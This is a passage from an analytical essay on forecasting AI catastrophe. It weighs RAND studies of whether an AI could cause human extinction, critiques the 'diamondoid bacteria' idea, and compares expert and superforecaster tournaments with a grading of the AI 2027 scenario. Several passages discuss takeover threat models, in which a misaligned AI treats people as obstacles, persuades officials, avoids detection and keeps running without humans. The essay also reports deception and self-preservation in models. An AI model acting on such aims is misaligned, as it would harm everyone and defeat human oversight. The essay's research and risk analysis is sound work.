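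The Observatory's argument has its own weak point, which is the assumption that control would last. If an AI in control has a chance h of completing the extinction in any given year, and humans have a chance r of regaining control, the probability that extinction comes first is

h / (h + r)

If the AI has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction and humans have a 1% chance each year of removing it from power, the chance that it eventually causes extinction is a half. If the humans' yearly chance is 9%, that falls to a tenth. Unlimited time helps the AI only if it can stay in power, which depends on politics and on how the AI behaves, and hardly at all on weapons.

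The argument also doesn't support a date, because an AI with no deadline could take three years to cause extinction or a thousand times longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues have their AI kill nearly everyone within three years of the point when they think humans probably lost their last chance of control. If the chance of extinction after a takeover were 1% a year, the chance within three years would be about 3%.

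### Whether RAND answered the scenario's question

RAND's team mostly asked what an AI could do against today's arsenals, monitoring and human-run power grid. AI 2027 raises a broader question, because its AI has spent more than two years directing a robot economy by the time it attacks. For example, the finding about 12,000 warheads does not carry over to a world with a million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that a full nuclear exchange with present arsenals seems unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that such a winter would be much more likely if an industrial boom had made the arsenals orders of magnitude larger.

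RAND's standard was stricter in one respect than most readers would want, because an attack that left 800,000 people alive would not count as extinction but would still end civilisation. "Immensely hard" refers to killing the last survivors and doesn't estimate how hard it would be to kill most people.

The most useful part of the study for judging AI 2027 is a list of four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any route, all of which the scenario includes.

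| RAND's condition | How the race ending meets it | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | An AI with misaligned goals treats people as an obstacle | Machine learning researchers |
| Control of key physical systems | Governments hand over authority, and AIs direct the factories | Political scientists, military scholars, engineers |
| Ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Officials come to depend on the AI's advice | Machine learning researchers, political scientists |
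| Ability to continue without people | Robots maintain and build the machinery | Manufacturing and energy engineers |

So someone could accept all of RAND's findings and still believe AI 2027's race ending. The dispute would shift mainly to the scenario's earlier claims about hidden goals, political surrender and self-sufficient industry. Some dispute about biology would remain, because Vermeer's article doesn't discuss an infection that spreads to almost everyone unnoticed, like the one in the scenario. Kaveh's doubt that anyone could prepare a worldwide attack in secret also applies mainly to an AI that has not yet taken over.

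Evidence on loss of control is thin as well. A separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, reports warning signs in advanced models, including deception and self-preservation, but no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause one, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That conclusion does not cover the later systems described in AI 2027.

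### Six hazards and their analysts

In an earlier RAND study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assigned each of six global threats to its own named analysts. In 2022 the US Congress had ordered an assessment of these threats over the next 30 years. The analysts searched four research databases by keyword and reported on each threat's causes, likelihood and consequences, and on the quality of the evidence.

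| Hazard | Analysts | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Yonekura, LaTourrette, Goldfeld | About once in 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroids and comets | Osburg | Objects 3 km across, about once in 10 million years | Record of past impacts, and telescope observations |
| Climate change | Preston, Van Abel | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
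| Pandemics | Gerstein, Espinosa | Natural ones becoming more frequent | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | Geist, Moon | Published estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| AI | Kalra, Lathrop | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The volcanic figure implies a 0.2% chance of a supereruption over 30 years, and the asteroid figure implies about a three-in-a-million chance of a 3-kilometre impact over the same period. The analysts could give such numbers because these events have happened many times. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, for example. Assigning a specialist to each subject is good practice, but specialists on AI have no record of past takeovers to draw on.

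The AI chapter treats AI mainly as something that makes the other threats worse, because AI has no physical effect of its own. It dismisses takeover scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles" and finds no compelling evidence that a takeover could occur within 30 years. The two works it cites there are about AI consciousness and whether language models gain abilities suddenly, not takeover. The chapter has also become dated, since its examples of capable systems are GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Elsewhere in the assessment, Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is "not a proxy for low probability". By that standard, the chapter should have left the question of takeover open despite the lack of evidence.

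RAND described each of the hazards it understood least as a "storyline", a chain of causes and effects, and made little use of probabilities for them. It chose storylines partly because they let analysts see which links they understand and which they don't. Scenario authors could fairly cite this in support of their own method, although RAND's storylines don't date events to a particular month and year.

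The AI chapter also discusses what a supercapable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe, which the 2025 study examines. Lathrop and Moon worked on both the 2024 assessment and the 2025 study, but the analysts who had covered pandemics and climate change were not among the later study's authors. Moon covered nuclear war in 2024, which may help explain why the nuclear finding is the most definite of the three. The two studies still differ on nuclear war, since the 2024 assessment stated that its ecological damage could result in human extinction, while Vermeer's team thought in 2025 that it most likely would not. Both statements allow for doubt, but they give different impressions of the risk.

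### The case of "diamondoid bacteria"

RAND's analysts chose well-known mechanisms. A more exotic one had circulated for years among people worried about AI, mostly without anyone checking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suggested that a superintelligence might design "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines of diamond-like material that would copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

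In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023) investigated what the phrase referred to and how far the research behind it had progressed. titotal runs computer simulations of matter at the nanoscale but disclaims specific expertise in this topic, and so asked Philip Moriarty, a professor at the University of Nottingham who knows the experimental side of the field, about the experiments.

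The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" does not come from the scientific literature. Its earliest appearance online seems to be a Twitter post from September 2021, and titotal suspected that Yudkowsky coined it to make the machines easier to picture. The machines would not be bacteria in any ordinary sense. The actual research is on diamond mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond by placing atoms one by one with a fine tip. Theorists had simulated the steps in some detail, but experimenters had not managed to build diamond this way. titotal doubted that an AI could get from there to working machines quickly, even with help from machine learning.

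*Grey goo is unlikely* quotes a more basic worry that chemists have long had. An atom moved to the right place will react in the right way only if the surrounding atoms are also arranged correctly. Arranging them takes something very like an enzyme, which living things already use. A designer who ends up with enzymes may have lost much of the advantage that diamond was supposed to provide.

Defenders did not mainly dispute the laboratory record. One critic of the post called the evidence a non sequitur that did nothing to resolve the real disagreement. In reply, titotal said the post investigated one method Yudkowsky had proposed and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. Elsewhere, a defender of the idea said the example was meant as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since physics allows machines stronger than anything in biology, and that it could probably do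 something worse.

But a lower bound depends on the example that supports it. If the example turns out to be wrong, the bound may still be true, but the example no longer gives a reason to believe it. titotal's check therefore matters even on the defenders' own reading. It doesn't affect AI 2027, where the AI uses other weapons.

### Mechanisms that nobody has named

Specialists can test a named mechanism because it involves specific materials, quantities and times. Scenario authors and their defenders often claim instead that a superintelligence would find some mechanism, perhaps one that no human has thought of. Refuting examples, however many, cannot disprove this claim, but it can make the claim less likely. How much less likely depends on how well the examples represent the possible mechanisms.

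Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the known routes would work, a 30% chance that only an unknown one would, and a 50% chance that none would. If specialists then rule out all the known routes, the chance that some route works falls from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If the same person had started with 40% on the known routes and 10% on only an unknown one, the chance would fall to 10/60, or about 17%. People who expect a superintelligence to surprise everyone will barely change their minds, which is reasonable if they expected this before the specialists reported. Someone who cited diamondoid bacteria as a strong reason for concern should lower their estimate more.

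*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. The growing list of recognised dangers gives this some support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, cites a technical report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. But this doesn't show that threats we struggle to conceive of are probable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how present systems could become a catastrophic threat, and an argument without a mechanism gives specialists nothing to test.

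The most direct evidence about mechanisms that nobody has described concerns the requirements that all mechanisms share. Every route to extinction has to reach people on remote islands and in submarines, and any AI that outlives humanity needs power and spare parts. RAND's four conditions are requirements of this kind, so they are more informative about unknown mechanisms than the verdicts on the three routes are. If robots could not yet keep a data centre running for a year without human help, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too, though this would matter only to an AI that cared about surviving. Engineers could measure how close robots are to doing this.

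Experiments could also show how often a stronger searcher finds what specialists have missed. Researchers might ask security experts to list every way into a simulated computer network, then let an AI attack it and count how many of its successful attacks were on the list. The higher the share, the more the experts' lists could be trusted as a guide to what an AI could do. If the list included few of the successful attacks, ruling out the listed ones would be weak evidence that the network was safe.

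Results from software would probably exaggerate the danger elsewhere, because an AI can try thousands of attacks on a simulated network in an afternoon. In diamond mechanosynthesis, by contrast, experiments are slow and often fail, which has held up progress. A fairer test would use a harmless problem where every idea has to be tested in a laboratory, such as finding a new industrial catalyst. Chemists would first list the approaches they thought could work. The researchers would then record whether the AI succeeded with one the chemists hadn't listed, and how many rounds of experiments it needed.

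## Tests of specialists against generalist forecasters

Understanding how a mechanism works and estimating its probability well are different skills. In the best-known study of the difference, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were barely better than chance and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. People forecasting in their own speciality did about as well as well-read outsiders. Style of thinking mattered more than speciality. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range forecasts in their own field.

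The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later worked out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions were usually right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the environment must be regular enough to learn from and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

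The claims in AI 2027 meet these conditions to very different degrees. People who forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, can use past trends and learn the answer within months. Engineers have seen many factories built, which helps them judge ordinary construction times but helps less with robot crews under a superintelligence. Nobody has practice judging how an economy grows once machines do all the work, or whether an AI would kill everyone. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject where feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find.

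However, both conditions concern intuition, not calculation. Calculating how hot Mercury's surface would get while the planet was being dismantled doesn't require experience of such projects, and anyone can check each line of the calculation. Specialists are therefore more reliable about what physics rules out than about how soon something will happen.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

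The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists among those who answered the questions on AI risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute planned to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' forecasting skill to produce an agreed estimate.

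Participants worked through four stages, in which they discussed their forecasts and written reasons with a team and revised them. They could win prizes for good explanations. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030, which gave the highest scores to participants who most closely predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say.

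The specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Any fall in world population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the institute also asked how likely extinction would be if AGI had arrived by 2070. The table gives the median answers.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
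|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, everyone who answered | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| The same, only those who took the later survey | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming that AGI would arrive reduced the ratio between the two groups' forecasts only from nine to six, so they disagreed about more than when it would arrive. Allowing another century reduced the ratio much further, so a good part of the dispute may have been about how quickly disaster would follow. The specialists' later answers come from only 21 to 23 people, and the later survey did not define extinction in detail.

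The teams' written arguments help explain why knowledge of AI didn't settle the matter. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied by listing possible means, including nanobots, biological weapons and attacks on supply chains. The tournament's AI specialists had an advantage over the superforecasters in judging whether advanced AI would arrive and what goals it might have, but judging the means of extinction requires expertise in biology and engineering, fields in which both groups were outsiders.

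Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

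Several participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Discussion took place in slow comment threads, and one participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Other readers pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% therefore comes from a small group that was unusually likely to have worried about AI beforehand, and may differ from what AI researchers in general would say.

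The wording of a question can also matter more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. One of its employees expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. Even an effect of one order of magnitude would be larger than the gap between the specialists and the generalists.

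Reciprocal scoring doesn't show who was right either. Participants with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, which was only five people. Superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Specialists also earn no points under this method for noticing a danger that everyone else has missed.

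The Forecasting Research Institute later gathered 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This time the two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

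### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
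| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results surprised both groups, and each surprised the superforecasters more. The results all reflect language models improving faster than expected. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is a modest advantage. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only independent results would justify that.

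Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the advantage disappeared, and superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, well within the range of chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, so some kind of knowledge or practice clearly helps.

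Neither group's typical member beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. That is close to what Tetlock found with political experts. These methods had an advantage in this set because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than choosing one group over the other.

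### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament had about 30 AI specialists and closed just before the release of ChatGPT. The institute's next project is larger and follows the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts that began in June 2025. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions.

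The median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. The superforecasters mostly agreed but expected slightly less progress. Forecasts about AI varied little between kinds of expert, such as economists and computer scientists, and the differences were rarely statistically significant.

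These comparisons were between forecasts made before anyone knew the answers, so they don't establish whether a forecaster's field affects accuracy. A panel can agree and still be wrong, and the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The panel also draws its experts from computing, economics, industry and policy, so its results can't show whether a manufacturing engineer or an epidemiologist would have answered differently.

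Murphy and colleagues asked experts to predict how panellists would vote in 2030 when choosing between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, and this result was widely quoted. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

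The panel answered some of the same questions again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups now expected AI to matter more by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between them by more than half.

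On some questions the order had reversed. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts did, and their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. The specialists' earlier lead may have come mainly from seeing the evidence sooner. Generalists can catch up when evidence is public and arrives every few weeks, as it does for AI, but would find it harder on a subject like the supply of industrial bearings, where much of the evidence is known only to people in the trade.

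### Economists' forecasts under rapid progress

A forecast of how AI will affect the economy combines at least two judgements, one about what AI will be able to do and one about what the economy will do with it. If p is the probability of rapid AI progress, expected growth is

growth = p × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth otherwise)

Suppose an AI researcher gives rapid AI progress a 50% chance and thinks it would bring economic growth of 4% a year, while an economist gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 12%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. If asked only to forecast growth, both will say 3%, although they disagree about AI and about economics. Asking each to assume rapid progress exposes their disagreement about economics, and it means that nobody has to be an expert on both subjects.

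Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In the "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people. The scenario describes what AI could do at the same cost and reliability as a human, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

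The groups made similar forecasts of AI progress. Economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, AI experts 62% and superforecasters 55%. Economists gave the rapid scenario alone a 14% chance.

Assuming the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast American growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without any assumption about AI. The economists expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62%, and attributed roughly half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years, and one growing at 7%, the top of the economists' 80% range, doubles in about ten. The 200-fold rise in AI 2040 implies growth of about 70% a year.

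Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast people thought AI would improve. People disagreed more within each group than between groups. The experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4% under rapid progress, so expertise in AI didn't by itself lead people to expect an industrial explosion.

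The economists gave several reasons for their caution. Personal computers, like electrification, took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. No developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture its workers, so economists have had no feedback on how such an economy behaves. Construction times matter, but Binder included them in his model and still found that a fully automated economy would double in four to five years, or grow 15% to 19% a year.

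Most of the difference seems to be about adoption. Economists who expect more than half of adults to still be in the labour force in 2050 can't be imagining that robots have replaced everyone, even though the scenario they were given includes robots that could do most of the work. They may be right that laws, habits and investment would slow the adoption of robots. But in AI 2027, governments remove those obstacles within months because they fear losing a race.

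METR (2025) piloted conditional questions about an earlier step with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. It asked how much AI progress would speed up, and what would happen to society, under several hypothetical conditions. Because so few people took part, the pilot is mainly useful as a model for larger surveys.

### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated progress, and Todd thinks their overestimate was small.

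The forecasting errors were large. Todd, a member of the expert panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

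Todd's account of his own mistakes is probably more useful than his ranking. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would stay on its recent faster trend or return to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between them. He also underestimated how much scores can accelerate when progress is steady. A score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20%, but he expected something more like 10% to 12%. Neither mistake came from ignorance of how AI works, and he says his forecasts improved after he corrected both.

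The ranking rests on a narrow set of questions, most of them about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, which all advanced together during a period of unusually fast progress. In such a period the most optimistic forecasters will look the most skilled, and the order could reverse if progress slowed. Todd also chose what to score after he knew the outcomes, and he was one of the forecasters he graded. He acknowledges that his earliest predictions weren't formal forecasts. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

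Company leaders are particularly hard to score, because they make many loosely worded statements and someone has to decide afterwards which ones count. They also see unreleased models and have a commercial interest in sounding confident. Todd's rule is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. The top of that range is three times as long as predicted, and a five-year scenario that slipped in the same proportion would take fifteen years.

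Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, forecast AI progress during 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact for a test of machine learning research, too low for cybersecurity and slightly too high for a test of software repairs. This fairly junior group, forecasting earlier, did much better on FrontierMath than most of a panel of eminent experts.

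These 421 forecasters were far from typical. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. People with shorter timelines were no more accurate than people with longer ones. The group did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They predicted $16 billion in annual revenue for three leading companies, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Being right about what AI can do helped them little in predicting how customers or voters would respond. AI 2027 also did well over this period, at least on the measures its own authors track.

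### Futurists and depth of knowledge

Eighteen months is a short test for claims about robots in the 2030s, but older predictions can be checked over a longer period. In 2022 Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google, graded predictions by well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. None of them did well. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%, and found others' predictions too vague to score.

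Luu blames forecasters' errors on what he calls a "cocktail party" understanding of each subject and a habit of applying a favourite big idea to everything. Kurzweil fitted a curve to past data and predicted that computer performance would grow faster than exponentially. Chip engineers at the time knew that the speed-up was temporary and that shrinking transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains. Luu says this was so widely known that lecturers taught it to undergraduates. A forecaster who had asked an engineer or read a textbook would have avoided the mistake.

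Consulting specialists isn't always enough, however. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years and argued that this made his predictions more reliable than those of journalists and science fiction writers. Luu found no sign that the interviews had this effect. Kaku still chose which developments mattered, and he gave great weight to anything involving quantum physics, his own field. Scenario authors who consult widely could have the same problem, because specialists answer the questions they are asked, while the authors decide what goes into the story.

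For contrast, Luu looked at people who knew their subject in detail. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right in 2004. In internal memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for software, and how Microsoft might lose control of it. The memos gave no dates, so Luu could not score them the same way, but he thought their picture of the future was far more accurate than any futurist's.

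Luu picked these successes from memory after every futurist on his list had failed, and he says this may have biased the comparison. Yegge was also forecasting only five to ten years ahead, in his own industry. Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft leader, was knowledgeable too, but he wrongly said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Graders also disagree. One of Kurzweil's admirers scored his predictions as 86% accurate, while Luu scored the same list at 7%. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky judged an overlapping kind of record more favorably. He looked at science fiction writers' predictions for thirty or more years ahead, found that Isaac Asimov had got about half of his right and Robert Heinlein about 35%, and called their record "fine".

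Luu emphasizes deep knowledge but thinks this is consistent with Tetlock's finding that specialists have little advantage. Tetlock's later work was on superforecasters, who mostly worked outside their own fields but did well by studying the details of each question and the limits of the data. Luu's successful predictors already knew the details from their jobs. Both groups had to understand the particular subject and learn from their past mistakes, and a job title did not guarantee that someone would do either. By that standard, Binder's parts list for a solar power system deserves more trust than a manufacturing engineer's quick opinion about the system, though a parts list from the engineer would probably be better still.

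### Physical technologies and later dates

Nearly all the evidence from scored AI forecasts concerns software over a few years. The tournament also included some physical technologies, and forecasters overestimated progress in these, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

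The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI, which sped up, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. Their lead on the AI questions may therefore partly reflect general optimism about new technology. Two climate questions can't establish this, but they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that people who forecast AI benchmarks well will also forecast factories well. Hydrogen plants need permits, buyers and heavy equipment, and a robot industry would too, unless AI removed those obstacles.

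Short-run accuracy also gives little evidence of who is right about extinction. The institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of these risks. This could mean that the two kinds of forecast require different skills, or that 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events, were too few to show who was skilled.

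More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if not, it will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only 99 to 91.

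## Scored predictions and audits of published scenarios

Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote another dated scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He published it as a blog post in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote, "He got it all right," then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

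The chip restrictions and the Diplomacy result came roughly one and a half to three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The propaganda prediction was about how people would use AI, not what AI could do. Alexander's verdict was informal and not independent, since he co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. The record is still good for a five-year forecast. Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 more speculative because it extends ordinary trends for only about two years before an intelligence explosion begins.

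### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The scenario places superintelligence 32 months after publication. At the overall pace, it would instead arrive after 32 / 0.65, or about 49, months, in May 2029.

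| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 0.65 figure depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The group sensibly preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. This gave between 0.58 and 0.66, which made the group's own scenario look worse.

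Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the weakest category was the speed-up that AI gives to software research, which progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. One of the graders replied that the figure was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting point. After the group wrote AI 2027, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI. The group then lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. The speed-up may well have grown at a reasonable rate during 2025, but from a lower level than the scenario assumed.

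The group judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on schedule, including early AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but often bungled tasks. Some of these predictions deserve little credit. For example, the group admits that the description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. The largest error was in predicting how important the public would think AI was, since the survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. The group thinks it may have picked the wrong survey.

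The scenario's account of early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up well, but its account of mid-2026 did not. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. "We aren't China experts," the group writes, but it thinks it would have heard if this had happened. It came closer on the best Chinese models, which it had predicted would be about six months behind and were about seven months behind. The leading American company in the story has also secured itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, but the group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI is secure even against current AI agents. The clearest misses of 2026 were in Chinese politics, public opinion and security, while the predictions closest to the group's own field did best.

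### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing AI 2027. The dates have since moved later and then back again. The milestones in the table differ slightly. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human programmers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for research as a whole.

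| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Sooner by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

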